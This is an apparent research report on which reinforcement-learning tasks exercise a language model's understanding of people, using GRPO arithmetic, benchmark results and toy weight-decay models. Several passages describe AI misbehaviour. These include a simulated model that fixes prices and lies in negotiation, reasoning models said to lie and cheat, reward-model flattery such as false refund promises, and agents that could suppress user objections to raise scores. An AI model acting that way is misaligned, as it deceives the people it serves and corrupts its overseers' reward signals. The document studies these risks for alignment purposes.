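# Which reinforcement-learning tasks make language models use their understanding of people, and whether that use protects kindness toward them

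## The question and the background it needs

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Companies train the models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude in two broad stages. First, the model learns to predict human writing, which teaches it a good deal about how people think. Then, in reinforcement learning (RL), the model's outputs receive scores, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Much of the RL that developers have added since about 2024 uses mathematics and programming tasks, where knowledge of people seems to help little.

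Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, disagree about how extensive reinforcement learning affects the way a model treats people. A model trained on human writing may acquire some kindness toward people as well as some understanding of them. Long training on unrelated tasks might erode that kindness, or the kindness might survive if it depends on parts of the network that the training keeps using. Researchers don't yet know which tasks use those parts, or whether that use protects the kindness.

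In one training task, a model solves a competition problem by counting the positive integers below 1000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400, and a short program can compare the model's last line with 400 and return 1 if they match or 0 if they don't. Another task begins with an airline customer who writes only "I need to change my flight". The customer may want a later departure, or may have just heard of a death in the family and not know whether the fare allows changes. The model has to find out which, usually by asking.

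Guessing at somebody's state of mind adds almost nothing to the score on the competition problem, though guessing what the problem's author had in mind can help a little. Such guesses plausibly help more with the customer, because booking the wrong flight is a failure even if every step is carried out correctly. But a model that always asks for the booking number, the new date and a confirmation might score nearly as well without understanding the person. How much a given task rewards understanding people therefore has to be measured and can't be inferred from the label "customer service".

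In this report, *human modeling* means inferring what a person believes, wants, feels or intends, and using that inference to choose an output. Psychologists use the older term *theory of mind* for the ability to attribute mental states to others, and they usually test it with questions about short stories.

### How a model gets from human text to reward

In the first stage, pretraining, a network learns to predict how documents continue. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, shows why this teaches the network about people. In one example, a pretrained version of Claude completes a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. David writes her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story well, a network needs some representation of what each of them wants and what Linda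 doesn't know.

Post-training is everything after pretraining, and RL is a large part of it. The scores used in RL come from two main sources. A *verifiable reward* is the result of an automatic check, such as whether the final answer matches the reference answer or the code passes a unit test (a small program that tests another program). RL with such rewards is called RLVR. For tasks without a checkable answer, developers collect people's preferences between pairs of responses and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict them. The reward model then scores whole responses, including their tone.

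A common way of turning scores into changes is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. The model answers one prompt several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's score $r_i$ with the average $\bar r$ of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation $s$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Training makes answers with positive $A_i$ more likely and answers with negative $A_i$ less likely. Suppose the model tries the integer problem eight times and gets it right twice. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets $A = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.58$. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, the scores don't differ, so the prompt provides no training signal.

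In this simple form, one number applies to the whole response. A correct answer gets the same 1.73 whether or not it includes a friendly remark. The reward therefore doesn't directly encourage or discourage friendliness, which can change only if it correlates with correctness or as a side effect of weight changes that serve some other purpose.

*Circuitry* means the weights and internal units that carry out a given computation, and two functions have *shared circuitry* when some of it serves both. This report also separates abilities from dispositions, because a model can have either without much of the other. An *ability* is something a model can do, such as working out that a customer is upset, and a *disposition* is a stable tendency in how it acts, such as going easy on customers who are upset.

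### The argument, and what it assumes

The argument is that a model learns to understand people from human text, and perhaps also learns some kindness toward them. RL then rewards outcomes, so it doesn't reinforce a disposition that has no effect on them, and weight changes that improve other functions may damage that disposition. But if the disposition uses circuitry that a rewarded skill also needs, training should tend to preserve that circuitry, and the disposition may last with it. The *training mix*, the shares of different task types in the RL data, would then affect a model's character as well as its skills.

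Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, gives a reason in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) to think that pretraining may make language models kind. He argues that pretraining turns observations of what people write in a certain context directly into a tendency to write the same thing, whereas people copy others only when something makes them want to. Nice behavior in internet text mostly doesn't turn into backstabbing when the situation changes, so a network that reproduces the text will mostly reproduce lasting niceness.

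Byrnes draws the effects of training as a series of pie charts. After pretraining there is a large slice of niceness that stays nice, a small slice of niceness that would turn treacherous given an opening, and a good deal of grumpy or incoherent behavior. In his account, training on human preferences removes the grumpiness but can't change the ratio between the other two slices, because lasting and treacherous niceness look the same to whoever does the scoring. RLVR then selects for success by any means, and in the diagram the treacherous slice grows at the expense of everything else. Byrnes calls the diagram oversimplified. He bases its last step partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than older ones, and he allows that some early training environments had bugs that rewarded cheating. If a model learned to cheat because cheating scored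 well, that shows the effect of a bad reward, which is different from kindness fading because no reward acted on it.

### Who expects kindness to last

The dispute is older than RLVR. In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed people who hoped that an AI raised among other agents, and rewarded for playing nicely with them, would come to care about them. He thought this unlikely for several reasons. Kindness helped human ancestors, but there are other ways to get the same benefits, such as keeping a reputation for honesty. Human kindness also has many details that depend on how humans happened to evolve. And an AI that starts to resolve its inner conflicts may discard its kindness in the process.

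Soares's remaining objection is the closest to the present question. People plausibly model others with the same machinery they use to model themselves, so imagining someone's pain can hurt. An AI with a different design might represent the pain accurately without the representation triggering any reaction in it. Soares argued that this sharing of circuitry is a quirk of human brains and that nobody should count on it elsewhere.

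A commenter who had reviewed most of the posts on shard theory (roughly, the view that a mind's values grow out of what it gets rewarded for during its lifetime) agreed that niceness won't simply happen. But the commenter replied that if caring depends on modeling others with one's own circuits, designers have learned a constraint they must work under, and that machine learning tends to reuse circuits in this way anyway. Another reader suggested "Niceness is contingent" as a better title. Niceness does seem contingent for language models. They start from a copy of a great deal of human behavior, so they don't have to develop niceness from incentives, which weakens Soares's points about evolution somewhat. His point about substitutes still applies in full, because a model can handle a flight change well without caring about the customer.

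A more recent LessWrong post, *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (Bostock, 2026), applies the worry to RL itself. It compares a language model to a market in which many small traders bet on the next piece of text. Pretraining has made the traders that predict people rich. An RL method like GRPO then moves money from the traders behind bad chains of thought (the working a model writes out before it answers) to the traders behind good ones. If the winning chains look less and less like anything a person would write, the traders that predict people lose money with every round of training.

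Bostock's conclusion is about superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, and about values that wouldn't develop as a human's would. The shorter-range claim that RL down-weights human-like circuits also depends on those circuits contributing less to successful attempts than to failed ones. That could easily be true for a hard integer problem, but the reverse could just as easily be true for the customer with the flight. The choice of tasks therefore matters more if we take the market picture seriously.

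On the other side, Marks and colleagues hold that pretraining teaches a network to play many characters, and that post-training mostly picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant. They expect training to reuse this machinery because reuse is easier than building afresh, much as evolution reworked one set of forelimb bones into wings and flippers. As evidence, they note that the internal features researchers find in a pretrained network, meaning patterns of activity that stand for a concept, usually still work in the post-trained version. They add that the features researchers can interpret may be just the ones that training reused. Their impression is also that their account had not become worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. They leave open whether it will hold under much larger post-training.

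Pretraining may supply most of a model's skill, but later training that adds little skill can still change the model's character a lot. Byrnes illustrates the first point with invented figures for a difficult proof: a random network produces it with probability $10^{-50}$, a pretrained one with 0.1 percent, a model trained on preferences with 1 percent, and the same model after RLVR with 30 percent. On those figures, pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 factors of ten of improvement, and RL would be choosing among patterns already learned from human text. On the second point, Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests and found that it also began to express a wish to harm humans.

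Some commenters on the more pessimistic posts argue that learned dispositions could last. One commenter on Bostock's post predicts that the motivations post-training strengthens will mostly persist as models become more capable, and sees the danger in rewarding models for merely appearing virtuous. Another, replying to Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), suggests that even a strongly goal-directed model could keep human-like goals if it was built from one that imitates humans. Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which millions of models are sealed in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and build their own science. He argues that something has to select which new ideas to keep, and that after enough centuries the outcome would depend entirely on that selection rather than on pretraining.

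Perhaps it would. The box is very different from an RL run in 2026, and the two camps disagree less about models of roughly the present kind than their titles suggest. Byrnes thinks today's language models generally aren't scheming, and Bostock writes that Claude "certainly seems aligned" at the moment. They mostly disagree about how far the training can go before the human starting point stops mattering.

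### Three claims that are easy to run together

The argument that customer service training keeps a model kind because customer service requires understanding people depends on three separate claims. The first is that the model uses its understanding of people to do the task, the second is that using this understanding preserves it, and the third is that preserving it preserves kindness. Each could be true while the next is false.

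Whether a task uses human modeling depends on the reward. In the flight-change example, a fixed routine might earn most of the reward without modeling the customer. Even if a task rewards understanding the customer, training may preserve only part of the ability the model gained in pretraining, such as recognizing an impatient traveler, and let the rest degrade. A model could also keep its theory of mind through a long run of integer problems simply because nothing in the run disturbed it. Good scores on a story test afterwards would then be no evidence that using the ability had protected it.

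The step from understanding people to being kind to them is the weakest, and Byrnes makes the plainest case against it. Hunters and soldiers apply theory of mind to the animals and people they are about to kill. Somebody without social drives who sees Ahmed in a queue learns what Ahmed wants and that the queue leads to ice cream, but this gives them no reason to wish Ahmed well. In most people, that wish comes from separate social instincts, which make the connection between understanding and kindness feel more necessary than it is.

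One argument for the step is that a language model, according to Marks and colleagues, uses the same internal representations for the Assistant as for other characters in its training text. This at least resembles the self-and-other sharing that Soares thought peculiar to humans. But the model uses these representations for cruel characters as well as kind ones. In GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, Wang and colleagues found a feature that responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and also drives the broad misbehavior that follows bad fine-tuning. If RL preserves all the representations a model uses for characters, it preserves the model's ability to play a con artist as well as a kind assistant.

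It is hard to tell from an AI's behavior whether it is kind. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice, because there are many reasons for acting nicely and some of them stop applying when circumstances change. A polite AI airline agent that scores well on customer satisfaction may care about customers, or it may have learned what satisfied customers write.

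Some tasks can even strengthen the ability while weakening the disposition. In one simulation that Marks and colleagues describe, Claude Opus 4.6 had instructions to maximize a business's profit, and it fixed prices with competing sellers and lied in negotiations to lower its costs. The simulation tested a finished model, so it doesn't show what training on such a task would do. But negotiation is one of the clearest examples of a task that rewards knowing what the other party wants. If training scored only profit, successful lies would score highly, and RL would make the model better at reading people while making it treat them worse.

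## Theory: which tasks reward a model for reading people

Training can exercise a model's understanding of people only if that understanding earns reward. To put a number on how much it earns, imagine two agents doing the same task. Both know the language, the rules and how common each kind of customer is. One of them can also work out from the available clues what this particular customer believes, wants or feels, and the other can't. The *value of human modeling* in the task is the gap between the best average rewards the two can reach:

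$$V_H = \max_{\pi \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}\,[R(\pi,\theta)] \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_0} \mathbb{E}\,[R(\pi,\theta)]$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the person's hidden state, meaning what they believe, want, feel or intend. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for what to say and do in every situation. $R(\pi,\theta)$ is the score that policy gets with a person in state $\theta$, minus any penalty the training applies, for instance for asking questions. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the people and situations in the task. $\Pi$ contains every possible policy, and $\Pi_0$ contains only those that don't infer anything about $\theta$ from clues. Each $\max$ is the highest average score that any policy in its set can get, so $V_H$ describes the task and doesn't depend on any current model's skill. It can't be negative, because every policy in $\Pi_0$ is also in $\Pi$.

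$R$ is whatever the training pays for, which may have little to do with what is good for the customer.

The formula adapts an older idea from decision theory. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply that idea to language model agents and credit it to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). Their version prices a single question $q$:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

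Here $b$ is the agent's belief about $\theta$, $V(b)$ is the expected reward of the best action given that belief, and $b_y$ is the updated belief after answer $y$. The agent asks the question when its value exceeds the penalty for asking. $V_H$ is the same kind of comparison, applied to the whole ability to read people over a whole task.

### The flight example

In an invented example, a customer writes "I need to change my flight" to a booking agent. Sixty percent of customers want the cheapest new flight and 40 percent want the earliest. The right booking earns 1 and the wrong one earns 0. An agent that can't read customers does best by always booking the cheapest flight, which earns 0.60 on average. If each message also contains a hint, such as a remark about a tight budget or a meeting at nine, and the hint is right 90 percent of the time, an agent that follows it earns 0.90 on average.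 The value of human modeling is then 0.30. If the customer instead writes "the cheapest one, please", both agents earn 1 and the value is zero.

Reading the hint may stop being useful if the agent can ask customers what they want. Suppose asking a question lowers the reward by 0.05, to account for the customer's time, and always gets a truthful answer. An agent that asks every customer earns 0.95, more than it would by reading the hint. An agent with no insight into people can do this by sending every customer the same question, "cheapest or earliest?" The better of the two agents without human modeling therefore earns 0.95 instead of 0.60, and the hint adds nothing. Even after a hint toward the cheapest flight, the more reliable of the two hints, the chance of a mistake is about 7 percent, which lowers the expected reward by more than asking does.

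The hint becomes more valuable again as the penalty for asking a question rises. At a penalty of 0.10, the best agent asks only after a hint toward the earliest flight, and it earns about 0.02 more than an agent that asks everybody. At 0.20 the gain is 0.10. From 0.40 upward the gain returns to the full 0.30, because asking everybody is then no better than always booking the cheapest flight.

Correction can also substitute for reading the customer. If the customer can undo a wrong booking for a penalty of 0.10, an agent that always books the cheapest flight and waits for complaints earns 0.96, slightly more than one that asks everybody at a penalty of 0.05. Reading the hint then adds only 0.03. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) models the conversation as a cooperative game in which the user and the agent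 share a reward but only the user knows $\theta$, and the user can reply to an action as well as to a question. When the penalty for correction was small, its method often estimated no benefit from asking over acting and being corrected.

Real flights have more than two relevant features, so choosing what to ask a customer also takes some insight. In Dong and colleagues' flight task, the agent sees which flights a customer picked in five earlier rounds and has to predict which of three new flights the customer will choose. Each flight has eight features, including price, stops and airline. Asking about all eight would tire the customer, so the agent gains by working out from the earlier choices which preferences are still unclear.

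Knowing more about a person also has no value in itself under this measure. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead scores a clarifying question by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's goal. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that such a score leaves out the reward and can favor questions irrelevant to the task. On household tasks with hidden preferences, their method satisfied 56 to 59 percent of preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many.

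The distinction matters for kindness. Learning that the customer's father died yesterday removes much of the uncertainty about the customer's state of mind, but it has no value in the formula unless the score depends on that fact, for instance because the airline waives its change fee after a death.

### Nine kinds of task

The table applies the measure to the main kinds of task. The values in the last column are rough estimates based on how each reward works, and nobody has measured them directly.

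| Task | Whose mind affects the reward | What the model has to infer | What earns reward without it | Likely value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math with answer checks | Nobody's, if the problem is clear | Nothing | Solving the problem | Zero |
| Code with unit tests | The test writer's, slightly | Behavior that the tests expect but the request omits | Following the specification and common conventions | Near zero |
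| Code from vague requests | The requester's | What the program should do | Searching the existing code, or remembering the project | Moderate |
| Search agents | The asker's, if the query is ambiguous | Which of several things the asker means | Picking the best-known match | Zero for complete queries, high for ambiguous ones |
| Customer service with database checks | The customer's | Goals and preferences that change the correct record | A fixed list of questions | Low to moderate |
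| Chat scored by a reward model | The user's and the human raters' | What the user meant and what raters like | Confident tone, tidy formatting, praise | Moderate |
| Emotional support | The distressed person's, or a judge's | What the person feels, and whether they want advice | Stock phrases of sympathy | High if the person's recovery sets the score, low if stock phrases satisfy the judge |
| Negotiation | The other party's | Their limits, alternatives and beliefs | A fixed schedule of concessions | High |
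| Persuasion | The listener's | Their doubts, motives and readiness to act | One pitch that works on most people | High |

The correct answer to the integer problem from the introduction is 400 whatever anyone thinks or feels, so $R$ doesn't vary with $\theta$, the two maxima are equal, and $V_H$ is zero. But $V_H$ is zero because of how the task is set up, not because of its subject. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) turned ordinary math, database, search and programming problems into conversations. A simulated user gives the details gradually, changes some of them and sometimes switches to a related task, while the original answer check still scores the last turn. On the grade-school math problems, the score of OpenAI's GPT 5.5 fell from 99.0 percent to 80.5 percent after six such changes.

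That drop doesn't measure $V_H$. The user has stated every detail by the last turn, so an agent that tracked those details perfectly could get full marks without guessing at anything unstated. The agent does have to know what the user wants *now*, which requires fairly modest human modeling. On the programming problems, GPT 5.1 fell from 72 percent to zero largely because it used up its allowed tool calls.

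### Agents that rarely meet anybody

In AI, an *agent* is a model that takes many steps and uses tools such as a browser or a code editor. Training an agent need not involve people, even though agents do the sort of work that people do in offices. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) points out that most earlier agent benchmarks gave the model all the information upfront and then had it work with its tools without further human input. A coding agent may work for a hundred steps from a clear specification without considering anyone's state of mind, and then $V_H$ is as low as for the integer problem. A single chat reply about a painful breakup uses no tools but may have a much higher $V_H$.

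Vague requests change this for coding agents. *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to shorten 500 real software issues, removing important details. Agents worked from the full issue, the short version alone, or the short version plus a simulated user who knew the full issue. Asking the user raised success by up to 74 percent over the short version alone, and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 percent of its performance on the full issues. None of the models asked anything unless the prompt told them to.

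Some of that gain has nothing to do with reading people. The agents could ask which files needed changing, something they could also have found by searching the code. Claude Sonnet 4 searched extensively when it couldn't ask, and Qwen 3 Coder filled gaps from what it already knew, sometimes correctly. So a training designer who wants to reward attention to the requester has to hide details that only the requester could supply. *Asking What Matters* (2026) takes a step in that direction by measuring which missing details most affect success in software tasks and basing the training objective on the result.

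Search agents show the contrast more sharply. *InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 210 questions that each fit both an obscure target and a better-known lookalike. The agent can search the web, ask a simulated user yes-or-no questions, or answer. GPT-5, the best of 17 models, got 13.73 percent right, while the best score with the missing details supplied was 71.50 percent. That gap of nearly 58 points suggests how much it helps to know which thing the asker has in mind. Models mostly didn't try to find out. Forcing them to ask questions before answering raised accuracy from 14 to 40 percent, whereas allowing more rounds raised it to only 20.

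Deng and colleagues compared models spanning 15 months. Scores on a standard search benchmark with complete queries rose about sevenfold over that period, while scores on their ambiguous questions barely moved. This would be expected if development had rewarded search and hardly rewarded asking for clarification, although a comparison of finished models can't establish the cause.

### What a customer service score leaves out

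In τ-bench, an agent talks to a simulated airline or retail customer and can use tools to change a database. The reward is 1 if the final database matches the one correct outcome and the agent's messages contain the required strings, and 0 otherwise. One retail customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. Her hidden instructions also include the line "You are in debt and sad today, but very brief."

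The agent earns its reward by returning the bottle, changing nothing else and mentioning the figures 54.04 and 41.64. Her preference about money affects which database is correct, so the agent benefits from finding it out. The program checks nothing that depends on her sadness, so an agent that notices it and responds gently gets the same score as one that doesn't. Even to learn her preference, the agent will often need only a routine question such as "which would you rather do?"

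*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer has to do some of the work, such as switching off airplane mode. Success fell by 18 points for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 25 for its o4-mini, compared with a version in which the agent read a summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. The need to read the customer could account for part of this drop, but the agent also has to give instructions and coordinate with someone who has some of the controls. Agents did tend to do better when the simulated customer was an office administrator at ease with phones than when it was a retired librarian who wasn't. Oddly, they did no better, and sometimes worse, when the customer had no described personality.

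Simulated customers may lower the value further by saying too much. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customers in τ-bench's 165 tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models tended to give complete information early, cooperate too readily, and quietly change course after an agent's mistake, whereas people pushed back. On a 0 to 100 index of resemblance to human users, the best model scored 76.0, while groups of people compared with each other scored 92.7. The people were paid crowd workers following a script, so real customers may be even harder to read.

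A simulated customer who states every wish at the start brings $V_H$ close to zero, however human the task looks, because the model has little reason to infer anything. Developers sometimes ask for this behavior. The guidelines for simulated telecom customers in *InfoPO* (2026), a paper on training agents to deal with users, include the instruction "Be helpful and cooperative". This instruction makes sense if the aim is to test tool use reliably, since an erratic simulator adds noise to the reward. Barres and colleagues found that the simulator made the task impossible to complete in 13 of 100 airline conversations.

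Persuasion is harder to reduce to a checklist because the reward depends on what someone else decides. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated customer on real conversations between merchants and app users, then used it to test language models as marketing agents. A conversation counts as a success if the customer provides contact details. The agents that wrote better replies didn't always get more contact details. A model rewarded for getting contact details would have to model people to learn what persuades a hesitant customer, but its reward wouldn't depend on whether the customer was glad afterwards.

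In the same work, about 51 percent of the real customers handed over their details, while general-purpose models playing those customers did so between 6 and 80 percent of the time, depending on the model. An agent trained against one of the more compliant simulators would learn to read customers who comply more readily than real ones do.

Negotiation is about as hard to reduce to a checklist as persuasion. Emotional support is less certain to reward a model for understanding people, because training can only reward what it can score. Comforting a grieving stranger surely requires understanding them, but if a judge gives full marks to "that sounds really hard", the model can't score any higher by finding out what is hard about it.

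### The grader is also a mind to model

A reward model's scores depend on what human raters notice and like. A language model can therefore earn reward by *modeling the grader*, which means inferring what the person or system assigning the score believes, notices and prefers, and choosing its output accordingly. The formula covers this case if $\theta$ includes the grader's state as well as the user's.

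A rater can give a higher score to a reply that is worse for the customer. Suppose a customer wants a refund on a fare that doesn't allow one. The customer is better off hearing this at once, and a model that understands the customer well would say so kindly. But a rater who reads the transcript without knowing the fare rules may prefer a warm reply that promises to look into a refund. A model that makes this promise because it understands the rater is also using an understanding of people, and it would get the higher score.

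A unit test checks the cases its author thought of, so a model that guesses what the author had in mind can occasionally earn a point that it wouldn't earn by following the written request alone. The table therefore gives code with unit tests a value near zero, not exactly zero. Such guessing doesn't help when the scoring program compares a number with 400.

Neither a language-model judge nor the database check is a good substitute for the customer's judgment. Language-model judges have their own biases. In the τ-bench study by Zhou and colleagues, GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the agent seemed by 55 percent of the rating scale, and its overall quality by 18 percent. A model can learn to exploit such errors if it can predict them. The database check avoids these inflated ratings, but Zhou and colleagues found it largely unrelated to the quality people perceived.

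The user's reactions can also be part of the reward. In *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained agents with simulated customers and added a score for each customer reaction to the usual reward at the end. A reaction scores +1 if the customer confirms, closes the conversation or supplies requested information, and −1 if they ask for clarification, challenge the proposal or change their mind. This gives the agent a reason to anticipate reactions throughout the conversation. However, a justified objection to a bad proposal also scores −1, so an agent could improve this part of its score by talking people out of objecting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this risk and keep the weight of the reactions at half or less, so that the verified outcome dominates.

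It is unclear whether a language model predicts a reward model with the same circuitry that it uses for people. If it does, chat training could keep that circuitry in use, but mostly for predicting the rater.

### What a small social share amounts to

Suppose that human modeling has a value of 0.30 on the 5 percent of training tasks that resemble the flight change, and zero on the other 95 percent. The 5 percent figure is illustrative. The average value of human modeling is then $0.05 \times 0.30 = 0.015$ per task. If a model lost all its ability to read people, its average reward would fall by only 0.015, which would be easy to miss on a training chart.

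The pressure on the ability is much stronger than you would expect from that number, because GRPO compares each attempt only with other attempts at the same prompt. Suppose the customer wants the earliest flight, and in two of eight attempts the model picks up the hint and books it. Those two attempts get an advantage of 1.73 and the rest get −0.58, the same as for two correct answers to the integer problem. These advantages stay the same even though 95 percent of tasks have no people in them. Social prompts are just rarer, about ten in a batch of 200, and contribute perhaps a twentieth of each update.

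Once the model usually reads the hint, training strongly corrects the occasional failure. If one attempt in eight misses the hint, it gets −2.65, and the other seven get 0.38 each.

The comparison can still fail to teach an agent to read hints, because all eight attempts at a prompt face the same customer. An agent that always books the cheapest flight gets eight rewards of 1 with a customer who wanted that and eight rewards of 0 with a customer who wanted the earliest. Neither group provides a training signal, even though reading hints would raise the agent's average reward by 0.30. Training can favor responding to the hint only if some attempts already do so, by chance or by habit, so the skill has to come from pretraining or earlier post-training.

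Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges small differences in reward. If all eight attempts book the right flight but four lose 0.05 for asking an unnecessary question, those four get an advantage of −1 and the others get +1. The advantages would be the same if four attempts had booked the wrong flight and four the right one. On that prompt, a small penalty for bothering the customer can therefore discourage asking as strongly as failure discourages booking the wrong flight.

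## Theory: when using a skill would protect a disposition

RL can affect the circuitry a model uses to understand people in four ways. If a task rewards understanding people well, training corrects changes that make the model worse at it (*maintenance*). If no task uses the circuitry, the scores don't depend on it, and it changes only by accident (*non-use*). Training on another task may improve performance by changing weights that the circuitry also needs (*interference*). And if a model scores higher by acting against a disposition, for instance by misleading a customer about a fare, training weakens the disposition and may replace it with the opposite one (*reversal*).

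"Use it or lose it" means that unused circuitry degrades, so how much a rewarded skill can protect a disposition depends on how quickly this happens.

### How fast an unused weight fades

Most RL runs on language models change the weights with an algorithm called Adam, often in a version that also shrinks every weight a little at each step. For a single weight $w$, one step is

$$w \leftarrow (1-\eta\lambda)\,w \;-\; \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

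The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size, and the weight decay $\lambda$ sets the shrinkage. The gradient is the current data's push on the weight. $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

A weight that receives no gradient changes only through weight decay, which shrinks it. With a learning rate of 0.000001 and an assumed weight decay of 0.01, each step removes one part in 100 million. The weight would lose about 0.01 percent after 10,000 steps and half its value after about 69 million. Raising both settings tenfold would still remove only 1 percent in 10,000 steps. At the original settings, the weight may not shrink at all, because ordinary 32-bit numbers are accurate to about one part in 17 million, so a change of one part in 100 million is lost to rounding.

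Published recipes are in this range or below it. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, trained with a learning rate of 0.000001 for 60 rounds of four updates each. At the assumed decay, those 240 updates would remove about 0.0002 percent of an unused weight. Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Helpfulness Hurts*, used a learning rate of 0.000005 and trained once on each of 1,500 prompts. They also used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, so decay couldn't shrink the original weights. Commercial runs can be much longer, but decay alone would halve a weight only in a run almost 300,000 times as long as Yin and colleagues'.

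So if a model's social circuitry fades in a run of ordinary length, something other than decay is changing it.

### Drift

Adam lets even weak influences move a weight, because it divides each gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. A weight whose gradient is a thousand times smaller than its neighbor's can still move by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, so a weight with a tiny gradient is much less safe from change than one with no gradient. Over $t$ steps, the weight moves about $\eta t$ if its gradients keep the same sign, but only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$ if their signs are random, because the steps mostly cancel.

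Suppose a weight of 0.02, an invented but unremarkable size, is trained for the same 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.000001. Steady interference can move it by 0.01, which is half its value. Random noise moves it by about 0.0001, or half a percent, and decay moves it by 0.000002. On these figures, steady interference is about 5,000 times as strong as decay, and noise is about 50 times as strong.

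Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) observed the effects of this kind of drift in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*. They taught small networks an artificial grammar in which each symbol had several interchangeable expansions, then continued training on text that used only half of the expansions. The networks soon stopped producing the deleted expansions. But when a deleted expansion appeared in the preceding text, the networks still understood it as equivalent to the others for orders of magnitude more steps.

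The two kinds of forgetting also depended differently on the learning rate $\eta$. Networks stopped producing deleted expansions after a time proportional to $1/\eta$, as a steady push would imply, but stopped understanding them after a time proportional to $1/\eta^2$, which fits accumulated noise. When Luo and colleagues changed the training objective so that it no longer lowered the probability of expansions that were already very unlikely, understanding still faded on the same schedule.

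Their main learning rate was 0.0001, a hundred times the one in Yin and colleagues' recipe. If the same rule held for RL on a large model, drift would need 10,000 times as many steps to do the same damage. This is a long extrapolation from supervised training of networks with 12.6 million weights, but it makes random drift an unlikely cause of quick changes in character.

Luo and colleagues found the same order of events in a network that learned English and French and then trained on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 steps, but its representations of French deteriorated only after about 100. When French text returned before that point, the network recovered its French immediately. When it returned later, the network relearned much more slowly. A model that has stopped being kind may likewise still have most of the circuitry for kindness.

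Every English sentence in the continued training also taught the network that French was less likely. RL on integer problems differs because the score puts no comparable pressure on kindness.

Small changes in the weights still don't guarantee small changes in behavior. At the learning rate Yin and colleagues used, 240 updates in the same direction would change a weight of 0.02 by about 1 percent, yet RL on chat prompts raised their model's win rate on one conversation benchmark from 4.3 to 61.2 percent.

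### A toy model with one weight

A single equation can represent all four mechanisms. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and nobody has fitted it to a real run:

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = s\,(a-w) - d\,w$$

The weight $w$ starts at 1, the value at which it fully supports kindness. A rewarded task pulls it with strength $s$ toward $a$, the best value for the task. The combined undirected wear from decay, noise and unrelated tasks pulls it toward zero with strength $d$.

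In the simplest version of the protection argument, the task needs the weight exactly where kindness needs it, so $a = 1$ and the weight settles at $s/(s+d)$. With a task pull of $s = 0.05$ and wear of $d = 0.01$, 83 percent of the weight remains. If the pull is proportional to the share of social tasks in the training mix, and a 5 percent share gives a pull of 0.05, then most of the protection comes from the first few percent of social tasks. A 1 percent share keeps 50 percent of the weight, and a 20 percent share keeps 95 percent.

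Kindness may also depend on a separate "care" weight that no task rewards, so its $s$ is zero. This weight falls to 37 percent of its initial value after 100 units of time and eventually to zero, however well the first weight holds up. If kindness depends equally on both weights, it ends at about 42 percent of its initial level. Using the rewarded skill protects the disposition only to the extent that the two share weights, so a model could still read customers perfectly after losing the weight that made it kind to them.

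The simple version also assumes that wear is fast and that the task and the disposition need the shared weight to have the same value. The table varies both assumptions and gives the weight's value after 100 units of time. The task pull is 0.05 in every case with social tasks.

| Training | Fast wear ($d = 0.01$) | Slow wear ($d = 0.0001$) |
|---|---|---|
| No social tasks | 37% | 99% |
| Social tasks that need the weight at 1 | 83% | Nearly 100% |
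| Social tasks that need the weight at 0.3 | 25% | 30% |

Social tasks that suit kindness preserve a lot of it if wear is fast. If wear is slow, almost no kindness would be lost without them, so the main effect social tasks can have is damage. Reversal is the case in which $a$ is negative.

The decay and drift calculations suggest the slow column is right, but they omit the side effects of math and coding tasks on social circuitry, which $d$ also includes. If those tasks push the same weights in the same direction for thousands of steps, wear could be fast.

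### Why RL may disturb less than other training

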